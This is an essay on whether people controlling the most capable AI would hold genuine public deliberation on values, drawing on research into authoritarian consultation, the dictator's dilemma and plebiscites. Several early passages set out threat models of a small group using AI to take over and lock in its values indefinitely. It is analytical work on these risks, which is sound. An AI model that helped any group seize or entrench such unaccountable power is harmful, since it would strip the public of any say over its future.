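# Would Secure Controllers of Advanced AI Consult the Public on Values to Gain Legitimacy?

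## What is the argument, and what would count as real reflection?

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, works out what is valuable before it makes major choices that it cannot undo. These include whether to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in every field) or settle other galaxies. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill developed the idea, and Ord gave it a central place in his book *The Precipice* (2020). MacAskill's essay *Viatopia* (2026), written for Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes the long reflection as a stable state of the world in which people debate the nature of the good life and work out what the most flourishing society would be.

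MacAskill's argument starts from the fact that people in the past were confidently wrong about morality. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes an interview in which MacAskill points out that Aristotle devoted himself to ethics and still defended slavery, and that people today are probably making equally serious mistakes. A civilisation that may last for billions of years has time to look for those mistakes first. MacAskill imagined perhaps ten billion people working on the problem for ten thousand years.

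Some people who work on AI have a different plan that is easy to confuse with this one. They would build AI that does what its operators want and leave the hard questions of value until machines can help with the philosophy. Wei Dai, an engineer who writes about philosophical problems in AI safety, thinks this is reckless. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) argues that humans are too easy to manipulate and too bad at philosophy to oversee such machines. He asked Ord whether the long reflection was meant to come before or after superintelligence. Ord replied that it was meant to come before, and that he thought MacAskill had meant the same. Ord also had no formal structure in mind. People would go on adopting most new technologies and would delay only the radical steps, until they could be sure that the risk was low or unavoidable.

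The texts are somewhat unclear about the timing. In the interview, MacAskill described the people of the long reflection as having "vast intelligence compared to what we have now", and *Viatopia* considers the period after superintelligence arrives. It generalises the long reflection to any intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future.

The order of events affects who gets to decide. Before superintelligence, a delay would depend on ordinary politics among many governments and firms. Afterwards, a single group may direct the systems that do most of the world's work and fighting, and public reflection would then happen only if that group allowed it.

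### The no-incentive objection

Suppose a person or small group ends up controlling the most capable AI and is satisfied with the values they already have. The no-incentive objection is that they would never convene a public reflection on values. They could get what they want without one, and nobody else could make them hold one. A reflection might also produce arguments against their plans, or lead the public to organise around those arguments.

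Several writers on AI supply parts of this objection. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that the powerful will have less incentive to care about other humans in a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work that people do). It warns of a static society under a locked-in ruling caste. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* addresses how long such a caste could keep its values in force. It argues that, with enough investment, people could build AGI-based institutions that faithfully pursue a fixed set of values. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and gave it the power to defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years. This claim is about feasibility, and the essay has little on whether anyone would want to do this. But if the claim is right, people could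 no longer count on rulers dying and their successors reopening settled questions.

It also matters who would be in charge. People willing to take over the world are more likely than others to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and callousness), according to *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson 2025), a rough research note published by Forethought. People with these traits seem unlikely to examine their own morals. But this inference applies only to controllers who seized power. If a company or an alliance of governments gained control through ordinary competition, its leaders would have been selected differently and might be no worse than leaders generally.

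The objection is weakest in assuming that the controller is "satisfied" with her values. A controller who suspects they are mistaken has a reason to reflect. MacAskill does not take that suspicion for granted. Forethought's essay lists people's motivation to reflect on their values among the things a society would have to cultivate, and Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* treats it as an open question whether future people will deliberately aim at a good future. But even a controller who doubts her values could do all her reflecting in private, with AI advisers, so her doubt gives her no particular reason to ask the public.

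Stocker is similarly pessimistic, but for a different reason. If the first group to explore the galaxy stands to gain a great deal, it has a selfish reason to break off the long reflection early. The more likely it is that somebody will do this, the less anyone else gains by continuing to reflect. Stocker concludes that only authoritarian institutions could prevent this. If that is right, Ord's version would need a ruler whom nobody can remove, just as the plan to wait until after superintelligence would, and somebody would have to set up that ruler before the reflection had considered whether it was a good idea.

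### The reply

One answer to the objection is to look at rulers who already face no real elections. Many of them ask their people for views, although nobody makes them do it. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Rulers who are under no electoral pressure still consult the people they rule.
2. They do so because consultation brings them legitimacy or information.
3. AI controllers would want legitimacy or information for the same reasons.
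4. So AI controllers would convene a reflection on values.

The best-known evidence for the opening step comes from China. He and Warren (2017), in *Authoritarian Deliberation in China*, counted official documents on public hearings in a legal database at Peking University. They found 193 for 2001 and 1,833 for 2010, and the yearly figure then stayed above 1,400 through 2016, while the Communist Party was tightening its control in other ways. The count shows that a state with no competitive national elections put effort into procedures for consulting the public, though not how many hearings took place or whether they mattered. He and Warren explain the effort mainly by its benefits to the rulers, including legitimacy and information.

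The argument is much weaker at step 3, where it moves from existing rulers to AI controllers. He and Warren hold that legitimacy helps an authoritarian government by lowering the costs of conflict and enforcement, and that deliberation provides usable legitimacy only if the people whose cooperation the state needs took part. That fits a government that depends on taxpayers, builders and local officials, but AI controllers might need far fewer people. If machines grow the food and guard the buildings, a resentful public does them little harm, and if machines can also predict what the public thinks, the controllers have less to learn by asking. How much of each motive would remain is an empirical question, and the strength of the analogy depends on the answer.

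The other weak point is the word "reflection" in step 4, because the earlier steps concern only consultation, which is far less demanding. A ruler seeking legitimacy needs participants to believe that they had influence, and it may be easier to create that belief than to give them influence. He and Warren are more hopeful. They think deliberation confers legitimacy only where it has enough room, and includes enough people, to generate actual influence. A ruler could not fake it for long if they are right, but if they are wrong, the motives in step 2 lead straight to sham consultation.

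The long reflection would also require far more of the controllers than a public hearing, which takes an afternoon and commits a ruler to very little. At the length Ord thinks ideal, they would have to put off their largest projects for thousands of years. They may want legitimacy enough to hold a hearing but not nearly enough to accept that delay.

### What the terms mean

The AI controllers are whichever person or group directs the most capable AI systems and nobody can effectively remove. Davidson worries about one person or a handful of people using AI to take over, but an alliance of great powers like the one *AGI and Lock-in* describes would also qualify. The size of the group matters because the members of a large alliance have to persuade one another, whatever they think of the public.

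A ruler is secure if nobody can vote them out and they face no immediate threat of overthrow. Security is a matter of degree. A party that has governed for sixty years and still worries about strikes is secure, though less so than a ruler with a loyal army of machines would be. Most of the evidence about consultation comes from rulers who still have such worries, which is one reason to be cautious about applying it to AI controllers.

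Legitimacy here means a belief that the rulers are entitled to rule. It is a fact about people's minds, and a government can have it without deserving it. Four audiences may hold the belief:

- Subjects who think the government rightful tend to obey without a policeman at the door.
- Officials, soldiers and engineers carry out the orders, and they can stall or defect if they think the orders come from a usurper.
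- Outsiders, such as foreign governments and trading partners, decide whether to deal with the regime or to work against it.
- The rulers themselves may want to believe that they hold power by right, whatever anyone else thinks.

How well reasoning about existing rulers applies to AI controllers depends on the audience for legitimacy. When machines replace soldiers and clerks, the opinions of soldiers and clerks matter less, but a ruler's wish to think well of herself doesn't change.

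Consultation is any procedure in which a ruler asks for views but keeps the power to decide, such as a hearing, survey, comment period or assembly. A plebiscite is a popular vote in which the ruler chooses the question and the date. It can produce a result even if nobody has given anyone else a reason for their view.

Deliberation is a narrower concept, which He and Warren define as persuasive influence that arises from the give and take of reasons. They borrow the sociologist Talcott Parsons's idea of influence without a quid pro quo, which rules out threats, payments, and sanctions based on tradition or religion. They also exclude deceit and manipulation. Deliberation persuades people through the claims themselves, whereas people obey a command because of the penalty or reward behind it. Bargaining can qualify if the parties can defend the procedure as fair.

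Deliberation, on this definition, is a way of communicating and doesn't require elections, while democracy, as He and Warren use the word, concerns who holds power, for instance through votes and rights. The two usually go together, because people argue more freely when nobody can punish them for it. But a ruler can take guidance from an honest argument and still keep the final decision, which He and Warren call authoritarian deliberation. This matters for the reply because AI controllers would certainly keep the final decision, and that alone doesn't make whatever they convene a sham.

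Value deliberation, at one end of the range, is deliberation about which goals to pursue rather than how to achieve goals that somebody has already set. A managed ritual, at the other end, is a consultation whose organisers control the agenda and the result, so it cannot change the ruler's decision.

### Five tests of real value deliberation

This reference uses its own five criteria, listed below, to tell value deliberation from a managed ritual. They draw on He and Warren's definition, but no one in the literature on the long reflection has proposed them as a set.

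1. The question concerns ends. Where to build a clinic, given that everyone wants better health, is a question of means. How much health matters against liberty or beauty is a question of ends.
2. Participants can add to the agenda. In authoritarian regimes, He and Warren observe, political elites decide the subject and the place of deliberation. A ruler who does so can keep the most important question off the table and allow complete freedom on all the others.
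3. Nobody punishes dissent. Where people fear punishment they say what is safe, a habit known as preference falsification, and the ruler hears her own opinion back.
4. People exchange reasons, and the reasons can change minds, including the rulers' minds. Ten million separate answers to a survey do not meet this test.
5. The result can change what the rulers do. They need not promise to obey it, but there must be some outcome that would lead them to act differently.

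A consultation can partly meet any of these tests, and none of them requires a formal assembly. Ord expects the long reflection to continue the untidy process of philosophy, politics, religion and civil society that has produced moral progress over the past three thousand years, and he fears that attempts to formalise it could stall it. Controllers who left that process alone and heeded it could pass all five tests.

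The tests do not require agreement at the end, which may be impossible. Stocker, drawing on the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin, doubts that there is one answer to find, and points out that no one has reconciled Classical and Christian ideals in two thousand years. Passing the tests also does not guarantee a wise outcome, so whether AI controllers would hold a real deliberation is a separate question from whether it would go well. Dai's list of human flaws includes a weakness for plausible-sounding philosophy and a large, mostly unspoken concern with status, and both could lead a free and open debate to a terrible conclusion.

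An invented case shows how a consultation can pass some of the tests and fail others. A council of seven controls the world's most capable AI systems and holds a year of public assemblies on a question about ends, namely whether humanity should spend the resources of the solar system on lengthening existing lives or on bringing more people into existence. Speakers attack the council's known preference for longer lives without being punished, and thousands of participants change their minds. But the moderators refuse to hear any proposal to leave the resources untouched for now, so the agenda stays closed. The seven neither attend nor read the record, so the arguments can't change their minds. The council's AI systems also began work on longer lives a month before the first assembly, with orders to continue whatever the assemblies conclude. The consultation passes the tests on ends and dissent,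 half passes the one on reasons, and fails those on the agenda and consequences. The participants, who don't know about the orders, may well still come to believe that the council's rule is legitimate.

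## Why do rulers who cannot be voted out consult at all?

The reply to the no-incentive objection rests on two benefits of consultation, legitimacy and information. Research on unelected governments suggests other motives as well. The ruler's motives matter because some would lead her to encourage open debate and others to prevent it.

He and Warren trace the Chinese case to the late 1970s, when the Communist Party's ideology was losing its hold and its leaders began to justify their rule by economic growth. Opening the economy to markets made the country harder to govern by command. Officials had more complicated decisions to make, more people controlled money and could block those decisions, and a growing middle class, better educated and in contact with the West, expected more of its government. Under these conditions, He and Warren suggest, leaders have five strategic reasons to let people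 deliberate:

- It co-opts dissent and keeps order.
- It produces information about society and policy, which helps leaders avoid mistakes.
- It gives businesses a forum in which to deal with the government.
- It protects officials from charges of corruption, because people can see how they reached a decision.
- It lets leaders share responsibility for decisions that hurt somebody.

They offer these as hypotheses, and the history of one country can't show which of them mattered most. The political scientist Dimitar Gueorguiev adds another motive, which is keeping watch on local officials. *Retrofitting Leninism* (2021), his book on public participation in China, devotes a chapter to how ordinary people help central leaders do this.

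### How each motive works

Even a ruler who doesn't care what people want has to know what they will resist. People who only receive orders have few chances to object, so some governments hold public comment periods, in which officials publish a draft law and invite objections before it takes effect. In *Controlled inclusion in participatory governance*, a China Focus interview about his book, Gueorguiev explained that planners can adopt, revise or delay the draft after hearing objections. China's property tax has been repeatedly delayed after several rounds of consultation. He thinks the consultations probably revealed a lack of support, though he admits that he doesn't know the reason for the delays.

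Gueorguiev also compared nearly identical policies that some local governments had opened to public comment and others had simply decreed. Governments were much less likely to repeal or amend the policies they had opened to comment. The comments may have helped officials correct mistakes. But people may also tolerate a law more readily once they have been consulted, or officials may invite comment only on policies that were going to last anyway.

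Rulers also consult the public to check on their own subordinates. Central leaders can't watch every county, and local officials have reason to report only good news. People who live under a corrupt official often know what he does. Gueorguiev tested whether the centre acts on their complaints by comparing data on tip-offs with data on investigations and punishments. The two rise and fall together, but this may be because news of a crackdown prompts people to complain. So he used the reach of telecommunication networks, which affects how easily people can complain, to predict the number of complaints, and then tested whether the predicted numbers explained the investigations. Gallagher (2023), in a review of *Retrofitting Leninism*, reports that they did. The method works only if the networks affect investigations solely through complaints, and better networks might also help the investigators.

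Gallagher adds that the central government gains standing because people see it as a benevolent ruler fighting bad local officials. Superiors can also use complaints to discipline officials who are merely slow. In *Consulter sans débattre en Chine*, an essay that draws on research in China between 2022 and 2025, Li (2026) describes how superiors judge local officials partly by how they handle complaints. Beijing's 12345 citizens' hotline tracks response times and the share of resolved cases on live dashboards.

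Consultation can also reduce the need for enforcement. A company that has helped to shape a regulation has less reason to evade it, and if a village has agreed to a road, the government may not need police to clear the site. This motive is strongest where the ruler needs something that people can withhold. Business taxes can make up the bulk of a Chinese local government's revenue. He and Warren compare the resulting consultations to the origins of parliaments in England and Europe, where the middle classes paid taxes to monarchs in return for liberty and a political voice.

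Rulers also consult people so that they express discontent in ways that do little harm. He and Warren explain this with the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit (leaving), voice (speaking up) and loyalty. The party lets prominent dissidents emigrate and secures its members' loyalty with senior posts and privileges, but neither method works for hundreds of millions of ordinary people. Repression loses its effect with overuse and would endanger the openness that economic growth needs, so voice is the remaining option. By the time He and Warren wrote, Beijing's government was receiving more than a thousand petitions a day, and several local governments had set up citizens' juries to examine petitioners' claims. They report that juries in Aitu, a county in Jilin Province, substantially reduced the number of petitioners between 2011 and 2015. Others argue that public deliberation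 may encourage more people to petition.

Li describes channels that connect each citizen to the state but do not connect citizens to one another. When officials fix a blocked drain, for example, the individual grievance never becomes part of a common demand. Gueorguiev's "controlled inclusion" also limits how participants may coordinate, along with what is on the agenda. A ruler who consults to keep grievances separate has a reason to avoid public deliberation, which consists largely of citizens talking to each other.

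When every option hurts somebody, a ruler may want to share responsibility for the choice. As He and Warren put it, "I decide" implies "I take responsibility", whereas "we decide" makes the citizens responsible too. China's labour contract law set employers against employees, and no version could satisfy both. Gueorguiev told China Focus that in such a case the state can let each side voice its concerns, point to the disagreement, and then present its own decision as a benevolent compromise. Both sides may argue sincerely, and some of them may change their minds, even if the officials running the debate have already decided.

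### Fear spoils the information

A ruler who consults people for information has a serious problem if they are frightened, because they lie to her. Their fear isn't much of a problem if she only wants cover for a decision. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma, and illustrated it in *The Dictator's Dilemma* (1998) with the Roman emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he did. Greek cities sent Nero all the prizes from their musical contests, and their delegates applauded him so loudly after dinner that he declared the Greeks the only people who really listened to music. Because Nero could command applause, he couldn't tell whether anyone liked his playing. Wintrobe concluded that the more people fear a ruler, the less she knows about what they think, and the more insecure she should feel.

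The habit behind the dilemma is preference falsification, which means saying what is safe instead of what one thinks. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, argues that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide it for as long as the opposition seems weak, and their silence makes the opposition look weaker still. But the process can run in reverse. Suppose that in a crowd of a hundred, one person will jeer whatever happens, another will jeer once one person has, another once two have, and so on. All hundred will jeer if the first person turns up, but the other ninety-nine will keep quiet if he stays at home. The two crowds differ by only one person, so a ruler would have no warning of which one she was facing.

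In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran applied this idea to the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe. He argued that people who hid their dislike of their governments misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising. So fear hides discontent from a ruler but also protects her, because people are less likely to act on their discontent when they don't know how many others share it.

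This gives a nervous ruler a reason to find out what people think while keeping them from finding out what others think. Communist Czechoslovakia had an official bulletin on public opinion, and Kuran notes that every issue carried a reminder to researchers not to share it with the public, "not even" with friends. A free public debate might give a ruler the same information, but everyone else would get it too. A ruler who wants candour but still fears revolt will therefore prefer a secret survey.

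Nicolae Ceauşescu, the communist ruler of Romania, seems to have misjudged public opinion completely. In 1968 tens of thousands of people cheered him in Bucharest's Palace Square when he condemned the invasion of Czechoslovakia. In late 1989 he spoke there again, to a crowd that party officials had hastily assembled. He was visibly shocked when people jeered, and within four days he was dead. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) begin with his story in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, a discussion paper for the Pearson Institute, and then ask whether Wintrobe's conclusion follows. A large security apparatus makes it harder for a ruler to learn what people honestly think, but it also helps him crush threats.

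The model has two players, a ruler and an opposition, and neither knows whether the ruler is popular. Both observe what people say in public. A popular ruler always hears support. An unpopular ruler sometimes hears it too, more often in more repressive regimes. The ruler then decides whether to mobilise the security forces, which is less burdensome in a more repressive regime. The opposition sees whether she has mobilised and decides whether to challenge her, which is also burdensome. She loses power only if she is unpopular, hasn't mobilised and faces a challenge.

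If people complain openly, everyone knows that the ruler is unpopular, so she mobilises and survives. The harder case is when they cheer. The probability that a ruler who hears cheers really is popular is

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

where p is the probability that she was popular before anyone spoke, and q is the probability that people would cheer an unpopular ruler. What happens next depends on how repressive the regime is:

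- Under low repression, q is small and the cheers are believable. The opposition does nothing, and the ruler survives without mobilising.
- Under moderate repression, the opposition doubts the cheers and challenges her. Mobilising is still expensive, so she gambles that the cheers are sincere, and she falls if they are not. This happens only if she was fairly unlikely to be popular in the first place.
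- Under high repression, neither side puts much faith in the cheers, but mobilising is cheap. The ruler does it every time and survives, although she may have faced no threat.

In the middle of the range, repression therefore makes a ruler less likely to survive. The change can be sudden. Suppose, for example, that p is 0.5 and the opposition holds back only if it is at least 70 per cent sure that the ruler is popular. If q is 0.4, the opposition is 71 per cent sure after hearing cheers, and she is safe. If q rises to 0.5, it is only 67 per cent sure and challenges her. Unless she mobilises, she then has a one in three chance of losing power. She will take that chance if mobilising would cost more than a third of what power is worth to her.

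Managed elections can ease the dilemma by revealing some discontent in a controlled way. But Gehlbach and his co-authors point out in the published version of their paper (2025) that this can allow more repression. A ruler who finds a safe way to consult people may use the extra security to treat them more harshly.

Przeworski (2022), in *Formal Models of Authoritarian Regimes*, objects that models of this kind leave out most of what governments do. Rulers in these models survive by frightening and misleading people, never by improving their lives. Przeworski, who has lived under such regimes, points out that autocracies also collect rubbish and mend streets, and that some have probably enjoyed wide support. If he is right, a ruler might want honest information to govern well, even if she had no revolt to fear.

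Some regimes have found a partial way round the dilemma. The political scientist Martin Dimitrov argues in *Dictatorship and Information* that institutions can easily be set up to collect information on people against their will, but that only certain regimes get people to volunteer it, mainly through complaints. In an interview with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, he said that single-party communist regimes outlast every other type of dictatorship, and he credited them with a range of mechanisms for easing the dilemma. Their longevity could have other causes. Complaints are nonetheless likely to be more honest than declarations of support, because a woman who reports a broken drain wants it mended and is criticising a local official, not the ruler. But she and the ruler both want the drain mended. She is much less likely to tell a complaints office what she thinks of the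 ruler's goals.

### What an honest answer is worth

An invented example shows how much fear can cost a ruler who wants information. She has to choose between policy A and policy B, and thinks that A suits the public with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. A policy that suits the public is worth 100 to her, and one that doesn't is worth 40. If she asks nobody, she should choose A, which on average is worth

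0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 = 76.

If she asks and people answer honestly, she always picks the policy that fits and gets 100. Asking therefore raises her expected payoff by 24, and she should do it if the consultation itself lowers her payoff by less than that.

Now suppose people know that she prefers A, and that when they want B they say A half the time out of fear. When they really want A, she still gets 100. When they want B, she gets 100 half the time and 40 the other half, for an average of 70. Her expected result is

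0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 70 = 88.

Asking frightened people is worth only 12, so a consultation that costs 15 is no longer worthwhile, although it would have been if people were honest. If people who wanted B always said A, asking would be worth nothing, however many of them took part.

The example assumes that the public gives a single answer, as an assembly might. If thousands of people answered separately, and each person who wanted B had a 50% chance of lying, a ruler who knew that rate could correct for it. But she usually won't know it, because people who are afraid to say what they want are also afraid to admit their fear.

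The value of asking depends on how uncertain the ruler already is. If she were 90 per cent confident that A suited the public, even an honest answer would be worth only 6. Anything else that reduces her uncertainty, such as spies, experience or an AI system that predicts opinion, makes consultation less useful to her. The value of asking also depends on how much more a policy is worth to her when it suits the public (100) than when it does not (40). If there were no difference, she would learn nothing useful by asking.

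### Candour and applause

In the same example, fear raises the chance that the public endorses A from 60 to 80 per cent. This hurts a ruler who wants information to help her decide between A and B, but it helps one who has already decided on A and wants the legitimacy of visible public support. The second ruler may want to ask the public even though the answer can't affect what she does.

A ruler who wants candour has reason to protect her critics, accept anonymous answers and ask questions whose answers she doesn't know. A ruler who wants legitimacy, unlike one who wants only candour, needs an audience. She may prefer to leave critics out, and a question with a predictable answer suits her, as it does in many plebiscites.

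The aims of gaining legitimacy and gaining information overlap. Even a ruler who only wants legitimacy has some reason to listen, because applause from terrified people may convince nobody and because, under He and Warren's condition, participants must believe they had influence. Gathering information can also reduce her legitimacy. Surveillance may spare her the trouble of asking people what they think, but they may resent it when they find out. Gallagher describes a survey in Gueorguiev's book in which people who received new information about the extent of China's social credit system, a form of digital surveillance, came to trust the government less.

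Neither aim requires deliberation about values. A ruler who wants to prevent a revolt needs to know what people think now, and she could learn that from an anonymous survey. Deliberation helps her more than a survey only if she wants to know what people would think after hearing each other's arguments. A long reflection would be meant to find that out, but rulers want to know it much less often.

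### How secure are these rulers?

Most of the motives apply only if the ruler depends on the people she rules. Easier compliance is valuable if people can disobey, controlled channels are useful if they can organise, and blame matters if somebody can punish her for it.

China's leaders depend on the public to some extent, but perhaps not for their survival. China Focus asked Gueorguiev whether the top leaders could do without including the public in this way. He said they could, and pointed to North Korea, where a small elite rules fairly safely at a distance from the rest of society. But ruling this way handicaps the economy, because a country can't innovate or move on to more advanced production without involving more people. On this account, China's leaders consult because they want a modern economy that they can still control.

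The danger from the public may also be smaller than the dictator's dilemma suggests. Przeworski cites counts in which mass protest caused only about one-eighth of authoritarian regime breakdowns. If so, most rulers have more to fear from their colleagues, and a public hearing does little to keep them loyal. But he also thinks the distinction between threats from the public and threats from colleagues may be too sharp, since protests can divide an elite and a divided elite can encourage protests.

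Greater security also makes consultation less risky. Gueorguiev argues that control and inclusion can reinforce each other. China's censors can let people discuss a subject online for a while because they can close that one discussion later. Without this ability, the party might have to shut everything down at once. So a perfectly secure ruler would have less need to consult people than China's leaders have, but she would also run less risk by doing it.

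Gueorguiev says that when a single leader is the source of every policy, nobody can assess a policy objectively without seeming to criticise him. Gallagher thinks policy debates have become more muted under Xi Jinping, and cites Gueorguiev's suggestion that public consultation may have peaked in 2012. Yet He and Warren's yearly count of official documents on public hearings was only slightly lower in 2016 than in 2012. A government can apparently keep consulting the public while people become more careful about what they say.

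Some leaders may also consult people because they think they ought to, whether or not they need the public. He and Warren do not rule this out, and they note that China's neo-Confucian culture places serious moral responsibilities on those in power. They doubt that this motive is enough by itself, because a practice also has to suit the interests of powerful elites and fit existing institutions. That is a good reason for doubt when a ruler has to keep other powerful people on her side. If she doesn't, she could act on her conscience, but whether she consulted anyone would then depend on whether she believed she should.

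## What does a plebiscite give a ruler who already knows the result?

A ruler learns very little from a vote whose result she has already arranged, yet unelected rulers often hold such votes. In *Plebiscites: A Tool for Dictatorship* (2022), the political scientists Alberto Penadés and Sergio Velasco studied the conditions in which dictators hold them. Their later paper on the consequences, *The Effect of Referendums on Autocratic Survival* (2023), reports that over 41 per cent of authoritarian regimes held at least one referendum, or over 54 per cent if one counts countries instead of regimes.

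Unlike managed elections, plebiscites don't have to happen regularly or offer even a token alternative, and the dictator almost never loses them. Altman's *Direct Democracy within Nondemocratic Regimes* (2010) lists Ceauşescu, Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines and Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus among the dictators who used them repeatedly, and Pol Pot, Suharto and Hu Jintao among those who never did. Hu led China while He and Warren's count of documents on public hearings was rising, so a government can consult people a great deal without holding a plebiscite.

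### How a result that nobody believes can still work

Penadés and Velasco argue that a plebiscite makes it harder for a ruler's opponents to coordinate, even if everyone knows the vote is rigged and it changes nobody's opinion of him.

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 600 dislike the ruler, and each of the 600 would join a protest if they expected at least 300 others to come. In an honest vote, 600 people vote no and officials announce the result. Every opponent now knows that there are enough of them for a protest and that the others have heard the same figure. Game theorists call this common knowledge, and a crowd needs it before it can form.

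Now suppose people are afraid, and the officials announce 950 votes for yes. An opponent who voted yes herself knows the 950 can't all be supporters, but she can't tell whether the town has 100 opponents or 900. Even if she guesses correctly, she has just seen nearly all the opponents vote as they were told, which suggests they would also stay at home on the day of a protest.

Kuran's preference falsification normally happens in scattered conversations, but a plebiscite gets a whole country to do it on the same day. It may also make people police each other. Penadés and Velasco cite research in which people who privately reject a norm punish others for breaking it, perhaps to look sincere. Where this happens, opponents who say what they think risk punishment even from people who agree with them.

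This mechanism requires people to feel some pressure to vote yes. If they could safely stay at home or vote no, a huge majority would be real evidence of support, and a small one would help the opposition. The effect also fades, because opponents remain after the vote and can in time find each other through private channels.

### Rivals inside the regime

The other audience is generals, ministers and party bosses. Many of them know more about public opinion than ordinary citizens do, so the vote probably doesn't fool them. But getting millions of people to the polls and producing the result the ruler wants takes a functioning state, and by doing it he shows them that the state obeys him.

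Chile's vote of January 1978 is a good example. General Augusto Pinochet had ruled since the coup of 1973 with a junta of the heads of the armed services and the police. After the United Nations General Assembly condemned the regime's human rights record, he asked Chileans to support him against international aggression. The ballot had a Chilean flag beside the yes and a black box beside the no, and by the official count about three-quarters of voters chose yes. No law or policy depended on the result. Penadés and Velasco say that Pinochet's aim was partly to place himself above the rest of the junta. The air force commander, Gustavo Leigh, had objected to the vote, and he lost his place on the junta by the end of July. The clandestine opposition, which used the slogan "Do not say YES when you mean NO", understood that the vote was also meant to get Chileans to say yes whatever they thought.

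A ruler can also word the question to divide his rivals. In the 1940s Francisco Franco asked Spaniards to make Spain a monarchy again, with a king to succeed him eventually. Royalist officers must have found this easier to accept than a vote simply to endorse his permanent rule.

In other plebiscites, the ruler wants a legal change as well as a show of public support. The vote lets him overrule a court or a parliament, or remove a legal limit on his power. *Populist and Authoritarian Referendums* (2019), a Brookings Institution report, finds that African referendums have played a critical role in extending presidential terms and abolishing term limits, and that voters approved these changes by large margins.

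A large majority doesn't always protect the ruler. In 1953 the Iranian government won a referendum to dissolve parliament but soon fell to a coup backed by the United States.

### Do plebiscites keep regimes alive?

Penadés and Velasco tested their account on 268 authoritarian regimes between 1946 and 2008. The hazard of collapse (the risk that a regime which has survived so far will now fall) was more than 27 per cent lower for regimes that held at least one plebiscite, after controlling for average income, natural resources, other elections and regime type. The standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 6 to 45 per cent, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Because the data fit one of the model's assumptions poorly, they also directly estimated how long regimes lasted, and found that those with a plebiscite lasted over 46 per cent longer.

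Both estimates have a serious problem, because the researchers classified each regime by whether it ever held a plebiscite. A regime that collapses in its third year can't hold one in its tenth, so longer-lasting regimes have more chances to count as plebiscitary. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, because the members of one group could not have died before the event that put them in it.

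An invented example shows how large the bias can be. Of a hundred regimes, fifty collapse after 5 years and fifty after 25, and plebiscites have no effect on any of them. Suppose that 40 per cent of the regimes still standing in year 10 hold a plebiscite. Those 20 regimes all last 25 years, while the other 80 last

(50 × 5 + 30 × 25) / 80 = 12.5 years

on average. A researcher would conclude that plebiscites double a regime's life. But if 40 per cent of the regimes hold their plebiscite in year 2, when all hundred are standing, and the short-lived ones are as likely to do so as the rest, both groups last 15 years on average and the false effect disappears.

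So the timing matters a lot, and Penadés and Velasco found that plebiscites tend to come early in a regime's life. This should make the bias much smaller than in the bad version of the example. Their survival curves are consistent with that, since the two groups collapse at about the same rate in the first years and the gap between them opens later. If many plebiscites had come late, the plebiscitary group would probably have looked safer from the start. The curves are weak evidence, though, because few regimes of either kind fall in their first years.

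Long-lived regimes also had more time to hold presidential elections, yet in the same models each additional presidential election is associated with a higher hazard, so extra time can't explain every result in the table.

Most plebiscites came early, which reduces the bias, but the minority held late could still inflate the estimate. A better test would count a regime as plebiscitary only from the year of its first plebiscite, or take all regimes that lasted five years and compare those that had held one by then with those that had not. The main survival models do neither. Another bias may work in the opposite direction. The 2022 study found that plebiscites are more common where the dictator's own position may be unstable, and such regimes might be expected to fall sooner. The evidence suggests that plebiscites go with longer survival, but the figure of 46 per cent is too uncertain to rely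 on.

### Fewer coups, and perhaps fewer protests

The evidence on coups avoids the problem of immortal time because Penadés and Velasco counted the years since each regime's last plebiscite and compared the risk of a coup from year to year. They found no significant change in the year of the vote. The risk fell over the next few years, stayed low for about ten years, and then returned to normal. This pattern held in all three versions of their model.

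A dictator chooses when to hold a plebiscite, and he may choose a moment when his rivals are already weak. Coups would then be rare in the following years even if the vote did nothing. The study controlled for economic growth and for how long the regime had lasted, but what a ruler knows about his own generals is much harder to control for.

The result on protest is less reliable. In the simplest model (1,261 observations), the time since a plebiscite has no significant effect on large-scale protest. Controlling for the time since the last election makes part of the effect significant. The full pattern, in which protest becomes less likely for some years and then more likely again, appears only after adding the time since the last presidential election, which reduces the sample to 495 observations because many regimes never held one. This third model best separates plebiscites from other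 votes, but it covers a smaller and perhaps unusual group of regimes. The half of the theory about ordinary citizens, including the story of the town, therefore has less support than the half about rivals.

Velasco Monje warns in *Los mecanismos de democracia directa y su uso en contextos autocráticos*, the doctoral thesis that collects these studies, that the data may be biased, that nearly all of it comes from the second half of the twentieth century, and that autocracies may supply figures that suit them.

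### Who needs 99 per cent?

Some rulers go further and claim almost unanimous support. *Explaining the Paradox of Plebiscites* (Qvortrup, O'Leary and Wintrobe, 2018) analysed 162 referendums that autocratic and unfree states held between 1800 and 2012. Votes with 99 per cent approval tended to occur in autocracies with many ethnic groups and, to some extent, in "sultanistic" regimes, where one person rules largely as they please. They generally did not occur in communist states. In Penadés and Velasco's summary of the explanation, the first two kinds of regime need a way to repress people and make them affirm the regime, while totalitarian regimes already have an apparatus for this.

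The 2022 study seems to point the other way. It found that dictators hold plebiscites more often in homogeneous societies. Its explanation was that a message of universal support spreads more easily where people share a language and religion, and is less believable where they don't. The two findings are compatible, because one is about which dictators hold plebiscites and the other is about which plebiscites end in near unanimity. A ruler of a divided country may hold fewer plebiscites but want a higher figure when he does, since 80 per cent approval would lead people to ask which group had voted no. This is only a guess, but it fits both findings.

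### When the ruler loses

Pinochet's next plebiscite, in September 1980, had legal consequences. Chileans voted on a new constitution that gave him eight more years as president. There was no electoral register, the country was under a state of emergency, and the official result was 67 per cent in favour. The constitution also required another plebiscite at the end of the eight years, on a single candidate. The service commanders were to choose the candidate, and they chose Pinochet.

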